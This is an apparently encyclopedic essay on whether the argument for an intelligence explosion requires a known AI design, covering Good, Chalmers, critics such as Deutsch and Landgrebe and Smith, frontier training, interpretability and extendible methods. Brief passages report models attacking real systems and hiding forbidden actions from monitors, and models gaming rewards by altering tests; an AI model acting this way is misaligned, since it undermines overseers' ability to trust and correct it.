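# Whether an intelligence explosion needs a known AI design, or only an AI that can do AI research

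## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what it leaves unspecified

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems improving AI, so that years of advances take months or less. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to make another invention, he wrote, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

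The conclusion depends on a repeated process that Good did not spell out. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that one AI system has to create a second, the second a third, and each has to be better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The term also covers modest cases, in which people still do nearly all of the work or the gains fade after a few rounds.

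Good defined the machine only by what it can do, so his definition would fit a machine of any construction. He wrote that "no blueprint will be suggested", adding that early builders might conceivably work with DNA. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning premise by premise, also without specifying a design. The argument uses only one of the abilities in Good's definition, skill at designing machines, so a system that was very bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry, could still start the loop. Recent versions of the argument therefore require less than Good's did. They need only a system that can do AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems, including engineering.

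Most of Good's 1965 paper is about how to build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought the first one would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its neurons, and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. Its builders would find the right settings by speculation, theory and experiment, but they would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Good declined to speculate about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good thus expected people to need some knowledge of design only for the first machine.

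Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. But Good gave no quantities for the loop in which each machine designs the next: how much better each would be than its designer, how long it would take to build, or how much material and experimentation it would require. In 1965 nobody could have done much better, because nobody had a working process for building such machines. Companies now have a process for building very capable AI systems, and that process shows where those quantities would have to come from.

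### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is built around a neural network, a large set of simple connected units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the network's outputs. The model's design consists of its architecture (how the units connect), its training method and its data.

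AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to the architecture, a new way of filtering data or a better reward signal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of the research as a labour-intensive effort to get such improvements into one of the company's core models. People matter most at this first stage, where OpenAI's staff set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. They hand a growing range of tasks to coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), but high-level planning is still a minimal part of the agents' output.

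Researchers then try the idea in small experiments and repeat the promising ones at larger scales. This takes their time and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or serve the final model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares. It finds that most computing power in research and development is used before the final run, on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the companies never release.

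Ideas that survive go into pretraining. Developers first collect and clean the data, which can take a lot of labour, and then run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it picks up general patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as often the heaviest stage in both computing power and data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

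Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works, which needs far less human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding in computing power and highly demanding in labour, though synthetic data is now reducing the labour. Recent gains in capability have come more from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, than from making models bigger.

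Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Someone has to write the tests, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and interpret surprising scores. Engineers then add software that lets the finished model use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks. The company can sell the resulting agent and also use it in its own laboratory to help with the next round of ideas and experiments.

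In practice, the work doesn't follow a strict order. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks. It groups them by activity (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) rather than by stage of training, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur in every stage.

### Software, chip design and chip production

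An AI agent that does AI research improves software, which here means everything about an AI system except its chips, including algorithms and training data. AI could also improve the chips or build more of them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats these as three separate feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The percentages below are Forethought's own rough estimates and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

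| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What holds up the next round | Chance that this loop alone sustains accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months, less for post-training changes | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Refitting factories and printing a stock of new chips: many months | about 65% |
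| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, done by robots | Building new chip factories: years | about 80% |

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it for training data. Much of the skill in chip technology passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new process requires making something physical. Chip production would also need advanced robots.

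The loops also differ in what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor in use. This time varies even within software. An AI system might make pretraining more efficient, which helps once the next model is ready, or it might improve the tools around an existing model, which helps much sooner. A software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and training without more or better chips, gets attention because its generation times are short. Yet Forethought estimates that the software loop, though the fastest, is also the least likely to keep accelerating. If it proved too weak, a slower explosion through chips would still be possible.

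This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the difference is how much of the work AI would do. A chip design tool speeds up part of the job and leaves the rest to people. As AI systems take over more of the tasks in AI research, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the process. Under full automation, the limiting case, AI systems can do every task in AI research without people.

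### What builders, forecasters and the system itself must know

People who ask whether the argument requires technical knowledge often have different knowers in mind.

The builders of the first AI able to do AI research need a training process that produces it. How well they must also understand the system is a separate question. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, engineers can pose the problems, check the answers and reward success without being able to say how the network finds a proof. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed": training repeats a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and the resulting system defies complete description. Pachocki adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

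A forecaster needs something else, namely rates. Ord recounts a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to a finite total:

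2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the model, which includes no chip design, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but Ord notes that in the real history of computer chips the labour needed has kept rising. To repair the model, a forecaster would have to learn how quickly it rises and how short the generation time can get. Those are technical facts, but someone could measure them from past progress without knowing what the next chip will look like.

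Most methods now used for AI self-improvement require the AI system to know less about itself than the term "self-improvement" suggests, which is a mind inspecting and correcting its own workings. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new version of its AI model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude needs to understand the code and the timing results, but it doesn't need access to its own weights. Faster training code can still help to produce a better successor. An AI system would have to know far more about itself to repair a particular weakness in its reasoning by editing its own weights directly.

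Arguments go wrong when they confuse what one party knows with what another knows. People can train a neural network without knowing how it reasons, and their ignorance does not by itself prevent the network from improving training code. Forecasters also cannot infer from success in building such systems how fast the next ones will arrive.

### The two positions

Defenders of the argument hold that it is enough to specify what the AI can do, without specifying its design. They argue that people have advanced AI this far without a finished theory of intelligence and without knowing the next design in advance, because finding that design is part of the research. A system that can do the same work would find it the same way. The work may not require much genius. Anthropic observes that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind current frontier models, arrive years apart,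 and that progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. Each improvement in efficiency would enlarge that workforce again. Defenders grant that research gets harder as it advances and that experiments take computing power and time, but they think people can estimate how much these obstacles would slow progress without knowing the design.

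Critics hold that "able to do AI research" describes an outcome without specifying the engineering needed to reach it. Before an improvement reaches a new model, somebody has to choose a promising idea, test it at a large enough scale to be informative, train on it for months and interpret the result. OpenAI writes that a failure at any part of this process can constrain the entire loop. Ability at one step is poor evidence of ability at another. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that training on automatically checkable answers explains much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, and that this progress doesn't imply that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. A loop that feeds on its own output may also lose variety until it produces only noise. Anthropic allows that research judgement might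 not come from more computing power and data, in which case progress would depend on a new idea, perhaps a new architecture. Answering that the AI system would find that idea assumes the ability in question. Even a system with good judgement would still have to wait for its experiments and training runs. Critics say that to conclude that a capable system would lead to an explosion, one needs to know how much AI would speed up each step and how long that step would still take, which a definition based on ability doesn't specify.

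## Whether people must understand intelligence in order to build it

People have to build the first AI that can do AI research, and some critics think they cannot do so without a theory of intelligence. If the critics are right, the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on knowledge that nobody has, whatever later machines might discover for themselves. Good himself expected the first builders to need some understanding of intelligence.

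### The case for theory first

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the claim in his 2012 article *Design and the Singularity*. As Chalmers summarises it in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Aleksander thought that people would need complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology (the science of how minds perceive, remember and reason) to design a system more intelligent than themselves. He also thought that existing AI was too far from human ability for an intelligence explosion to be near. Chalmers answered that this distance might count against human-level AI within years or decades, but hardly against human-level AI within centuries, which was all his own argument assumed.

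People would need a complete psychology only if they had to design the intelligence itself. A clockmaker has to know what each wheel contributes to telling the time, though not the complete physics of metal. Someone who assembled a mind in the same way would have to know what each part contributed to thinking. Aleksander's conclusion therefore holds only if there is no other way to make an intelligent system, such as a process in which its makers don't choose the parts.

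The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion, though he starts from nearly the opposite view. He is sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is possible. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could think whatever a brain can think. Yet in *Creative blocks*, an essay for Aeon magazine, Deutsch wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades, because what sets brains apart is something programmers cannot specify the way they specify everything else a program does.

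Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people must explain how creativity works before they can build an AGI. He defines thinking as creating explanations, and follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Bayesian updating, a rule for adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can't replace this process because it only chooses among hypotheses that somebody has already supplied. Deutsch contrasts thinkers with chess programs, which he says have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 only by confining the search more tightly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A thinker can change the goal, for instance by giving up a winning line for a more interesting one or by inventing another game. Deutsch infers that thinking has no fixed, testable criterion of success, so AGI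 builders will have to give up the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

Even if thinking has no fixed criterion of success, a process that has one might still produce a thinker. Deutsch's argument requires that it can't, and his own history of the human mind counts against this. He holds that the brain evolved under pressure to preserve culture by imitation, and that for hundreds of thousands of years innovation benefited hardly anyone. Imitating a complex skill such as making fire requires guessing what the other person is trying to do, so selection for faithful copying produced creatures able to create. Deutsch also considers evolving an AGI from ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. He objects that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to run it without causing vast suffering. That is a good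 reason to avoid the experiment, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail. AI systems trained to meet testable objectives have also made discoveries in mathematics, though one can dispute whether they create explanations in Deutsch's sense.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further and argue that nobody will ever build an AGI, or even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

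1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

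In their sense of the term, a complex system's behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over that history loses information. They hold that the impossibility in step 4 is mathematical. They compare it to the impossibility of a general method for deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which faster chips or more data would not change.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown much less. The proof about computer programs derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a method exists. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey the known types of mathematical model, find each unsuitable, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no adequate type will ever be found. Such a survey can show that nobody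 now knows how to model a brain, but step 4 requires that nobody ever could.

Even if step 4 were true, the conclusion would still depend on step 2, which is the argument's weakest step. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any means. Most AI researchers aim to simulate intelligence. Human abilities also vary a good deal, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range, errors included. And people have long built things that they could not model exactly. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of such things include steam engines and computers.

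Landgrebe and Smith address the possibility that AI might work quite unlike a brain. They argue that every AI program is a mathematical model that turns inputs into outputs, and that no such model can cope with a world full of complex systems, whether people write it or a computer generates it from data. This version of their claim can be tested. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book came out, and by July 2023 Rapaport thought that it arguably could respond this way, at least if one separates processing language from understanding it.

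Landgrebe and Smith also need other premises to extend their conclusion about AGI to an intelligence explosion, which they call the Singularity. They think that a machine designing its successor would, at least early on, have to persuade people to help it carry out a series of highly complex goals, and that only an AGI could do this. But AI companies already use coding agents in their own research, so a machine doesn't have to persuade anyone to help. A system might also do AI research well without being an AGI by their definition, in which case their conclusion about AGI, even if correct, wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

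### Copying a brain, evolving a mind, training a network

In reply to Aleksander, Chalmers named three ways people might produce intelligence without complete self-knowledge: brute-force copying of the brain, artificial evolution and machine learning. He had already made arguments based on copying and evolution in his original paper.

The emulation argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to natural laws. It adds that people will before long be able to simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so such a simulation would count as AI, and he leaves aside whether it would be conscious. The people building it would need to know a great deal about neurons and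 their connections, but not how neural activity produces thought. They could work that out later by experimenting on the simulation.

Landgrebe and Smith's objection is most likely to apply to simulating a brain. They warn that an approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from the real one. This would ruin an attempt to predict what a particular person will say next week. It matters less if the goal is only an intelligent system, since a copy whose thoughts differed from the original's might still think just as well. Nobody knows how much detail such a copy would need. Chalmers guessed that scientists could simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these estimates were not science.

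The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight to guide it, so people, who have some of both, ought to be able to do the same much faster. Engineers would vary a population of programs, keep the ones that performed best and repeat. One objection is that evolution's actual history was too long and complex to reproduce. Chalmers answered that a process resembling it in the relevant respects could reach an intelligent system by another path.

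Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a harder problem, which Chalmers took seriously, that evolution may have been lucky. Suppose a universe has many habitable planets, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at the outset. One is that intelligence evolves easily and appears on a thousand of those planets, and the other is that it takes extraordinary luck and appears on only one. Under either hypothesis, every intelligent species finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have no observers. So evolution's success on Earth seems to leave the odds at 1 to 1, and engineers can infer nothing from it about their own chances.

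One way around this problem is the self-indication assumption, a rule by which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If each intelligent species has about the same number of members, the odds in the example become 1,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to this rule, but it is contentious because it favours universes with many observers before any astronomical evidence is considered. Octopuses provide more ordinary evidence. Their intelligence evolved separately from ours, and people could have found themselves on a planet without clever octopuses, so the existence of octopuses suggests that evolution can produce at least some intelligence without a freak accident. Chalmers didn't think this settled the matter. He gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

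Engineers can test machine learning directly, so they don't have to infer from the history of life whether it works. In 2010, Chalmers described it as creating an initial system and a learning algorithm that lead to AI in the right sort of environment. He gave it no special prominence and thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The AI companies nevertheless chose machine learning.

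### What deep learning changed

Early advocates of the intelligence explosion often pictured people designing the AI themselves, much as the critics did. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to improve itself recursively by reading its own program, working out what the parts were for and writing better ones. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is an extreme version that rewrites its own program only after proving that the change will be an improvement. Chalmers noted that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large. Both plans required people to know enough about intelligence to write the first version by hand, so the objection from critics such as Aleksander fairly applied to them.

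Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, moved the builder's work somewhere else. Consider how pretraining teaches a language model. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that did come next and computes a loss:

L = −log *p*

The loss is small if the network expected the right word and large if it did not. The program then changes each weight *w* slightly, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

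new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

Here ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The builders choose the loss, the learning rate, the architecture and the data, but the training process sets the weights. Neither formula contains anything about grammar, chemistry or how to plan a piece of work, so whatever the finished network can do with those subjects, it does through the weights set in training.

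Pachocki's remark that such systems are grown more than designed is now a common one. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares a neural network to a plant rather than to a typical engineered object such as a bridge, and cites the steam engine as a precedent. People knew for a long time that steam engines worked without knowing the underlying mechanics, and studying the engines eventually led to thermodynamics. Aleksander and Deutsch prescribe the reverse order, in which understanding comes before building.

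Yudkowsky's seed AI would also lose its special advantage if it were a trained network. It could read the program that trained it, but that program is short compared with what the network has learned, and the network would learn little from it about how it reasons. To understand its own reasoning, it would have to make sense of its weights, which people have found very difficult to do for existing models.

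### How far people understand trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained network. Researchers can see every neuron and connection, so the task looks feasible. They first hoped to match each neuron to a concept, but found that a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers, whose papers appear in the Transformer Circuits Thread, call this polysemanticity, and they built toy networks small enough to fully understand how it arises. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers had early success in 2023 in matching concepts to combinations of neurons, using other AI systems to do the sorting. By 2024 and 2025 the results had become much less clear. Methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models, different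 teams mapped the same model differently, and a combination that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to text with no religious content. When researchers used the maps for practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well.

Interpretability teams at two large AI laboratories have changed their aims. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make AGI go well. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the preceding year, it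 had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason was that a complete explanation is difficult, but Lindsey also stresses urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Partial tools can help with this, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not yet trust them as a main defence.

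Some researchers are more hopeful about fully explaining how AI models work. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its early evidence and that larger models are more orderly inside than people had thought. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the work is a real advance but gives no sign that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Labeling each neuron would still not explain how billions of connections combine to produce a proof or a plan.

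Even if Cammarata turns out to be right, the order of events is evidence against the claim that theory must come first. Companies kept training more capable models without a good explanation of how they work, during the same years in which interpretability researchers were abandoning their best maps of those models. Such an explanation might still help people build better models, as thermodynamics helped engineers build better engines, and it would certainly help them control the models they have.

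### What builders do have to know

Training a frontier model takes considerable knowledge. A badly chosen learning rate alone can waste a great deal of money. If engineers set it too high, the loss jumps about or grows without limit, and if they set it too low, the network learns so slowly that they run out of computing power before it has learned enough. The best value depends on the size of the network and changes during training, so they test values on small models and use the results to estimate what a large one will need. They also have to divide the calculation among the chips and keep it going when some of them fail. When the loss rises unexpectedly, they have to find out whether a bug, a faulty chip or a bad batch of data caused it. In reinforcement learning, they need a reward that the model cannot get by cheating, for example by altering the tests that its code is supposed to pass.

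Landgrebe and Smith use AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to show how narrow AI is, but the example is also useful here. The engineers did not know which strategies the program would discover, but they knew how to give it carefully prepared examples of play and set two algorithms against each other so that new strategies would emerge. The program could not have found such material itself.

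An AI system able to do AI research would have to do the engineers' share of that work. It would not need to understand its own mind any better than they do, but it would need their practical knowledge of training. People learned much of this from failed training runs, and they have probably never written some of it down. Part of it also applies only to the networks that companies train today, so a person or AI that introduced a very different architecture would have to find out by experiment how to train it.

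## The argument stated without a design, premise by premise

Chalmers left practical knowledge of this kind out of his 2010 argument. He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false, so he wrote the premises in terms of levels of intelligence and allowed any kind of system to reach them. He distinguished three levels:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human. Since the word usually covers much weaker systems too, "human-level AI" is a clearer name.
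- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

With its qualifications, the argument that Chalmers gave runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
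3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". Chalmers thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he preferred to claim less. The argument could therefore be sound even if AI took forty years to get from the human level to superintelligence, far too slow for an intelligence explosion measured in months. To support a quick rise, he added the premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

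A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as a government ban or an AI system's lack of interest in building a successor, and Chalmers thought these the most likely to prevent an explosion. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

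Chalmers admitted in a footnote that resource limits could be classed either way under this definition. If a laboratory doesn't have enough chips to train its next model, one could say that it has the capacity to create the model but is in unfavourable circumstances, or that it lacks the capacity. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the argument can be sound even if the shortage holds AI at one level for decades, so a forecaster would have to estimate resources separately.

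The equivalence premise, which Chalmers supported with arguments from brain emulation and evolution, requires only that some route to human-level AI works. The extension and amplification premises depend much more on which route people take.

### Extending the method

Chalmers argued from human-level AI to AI+ using the notion of an extendible method, which is a method of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent AI. If an extendible method produced the first human-level AI, people could soon improve the method, and the improved method would yield AI+. Both steps follow from the definition, so only the claim that the method will be extendible needs an argument.

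People can already create human-level intelligence reliably by having children, but this method isn't obviously extendible. As Chalmers observed, having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might change this, but it would add something new to the method. Brain emulation has a similar limitation. Once an emulation is accurate enough to think as well as the original brain, making it more accurate brings it closer to the original without making it more intelligent.

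Chalmers expected direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning to be extendible. For programming, he noted that people could improve almost every program yet written in several respects. LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* relies on the same observation. The observation is weak support for extendibility, because programmers can make a spreadsheet faster and less likely to crash without making it more intelligent. For machine learning, Chalmers argued more specifically that soon after a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, people could improve the algorithm and extend the learning process.

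AI companies have been doing both for years, and their models have become more capable. Whether this can continue past the human level depends partly on how the models learn. Pretraining on text that people wrote might by itself resemble emulation, with better training producing closer imitation. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check isn't limited to the human level in this way, since a program that checks proofs can accept one that no person has found. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size, and its value had been an open question since the late 1960s. In mathematics, then, companies have extended their methods beyond what the best people had managed.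 By Salvaggio's reasoning, we can infer little from this about work without an automatic check.

Chalmers also argued that even if a method that isn't extendible produced the first human-level AI, the resulting systems could help find one that is. Emulated brains, for example, could run on fast hardware or work in large groups. This makes the premise more plausible, but it assumes that an extendible method exists. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that there is no easy way to surpass it. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at or near the limit.

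In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method would probably not lead all the way to AI++, but replied that his argument needs a method to extend only from the level of an average person to just above that of the most intelligent person. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to devise new methods of their own. This answers McDermott, but it makes any further progress depend on methods that nobody can yet describe.

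### McDermott's theorem about P and NP

McDermott also offered a mathematical version of the objection. *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012) states that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, the theorem would rule out extendible methods in Chalmers's sense.

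Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data can quickly check that a given route visits every place and stays within a certain length, but finding a route that short may be very hard. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

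Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method demands too much. Under his definition, each round of improvement must produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every problem of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size depends on the number of rounds. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who have no fast general method for such problems either. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that P probably differs from NP, but that this doesn't count against an explosion. Muehlhauser later wrote that McDermott had agreed with their reply.

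The Swedish route shows why the reply works. Keld Helsgaun found it on 18 March 2003. Other researchers took another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, to prove that no shorter route existed. A driver could have used Helsgaun's route from the first day. An AI designer is in much the same position and needs a system better than the present one. The designer can train and test a candidate to see whether it is better, without proving that it is the best possible or having a method that works on every conceivable problem.

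Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, but it may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each just released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar conjecture about calculations built from addition and multiplication. Researchers had regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A day later, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Such a proof would confirm that no methods are extendible in McDermott's sense, but people could still have methods that are extendible in the sense Chalmers needs.

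### How gains add up

Chalmers supported the amplification premise with a version of Good's reasoning. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, which may be a human, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is the work of AIₙ and exceeds it by at least δ. The argument is then:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n greater than 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
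3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best system they can build scores 110. By the thesis, that system can build one at least 10 points better than their best, so its successor can score at least 120. The successor can then build a system that scores at least 130, and so on.

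If the thesis fails, the gains may shrink. The table shows several patterns, each starting from 100 with a first gain of 10 points.

| Gain in each generation | Total gain after 10 generations | Total gain after 100 generations | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves: 10, 5, 2.5, … | 19.98 | just under 20 | 20 |
| Falls by a tenth: 10, 9, 8.1, … | 65 | just under 100 | 100 |
| Falls as 10/n: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, … | 29 | 52 | none |
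| Stays at 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Grows by a tenth: 10, 11, 12.1, … | 159 | about 1.4 million | none |

Chalmers used the halving pattern to illustrate diminishing returns. When each gain is a fixed fraction *q* of the one before, the total cannot exceed the first gain divided by 1 − *q*. With a first gain of 10 and *q* = ½, that limit is 20. (Chalmers gave his figures as percentages, and if these compound, the limit is a little over 21%.) But if the gains never fall below some fixed size, however small, their total will eventually pass any limit.

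McDermott argued that Chalmers's reasoning was unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. Each system in the series must exceed its creator by at least δ, so if δ were 10, a system that gained only 5 points would not count as AI₂. This answer shows that McDermott had not found an invalid step, but the definition doesn't ensure that gains stay large. It moves the dispute to step 2, the claim that AI₁ could build an AI₂. Chalmers accepted that opponents could reasonably question that claim.

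Shrinking gains can still reach superintelligence. If each gain is 99% of the one before, the limit is 1,000 points, which might be enough. Gains that add up without limit may also come too slowly for an explosion. In the 10/n pattern, gaining 100 points takes 12,367 generations, or more than 3,000 years at three months per generation, Forethought's figure for training a new model. So a forecaster has to know how fast the gains shrink as well as whether they do.

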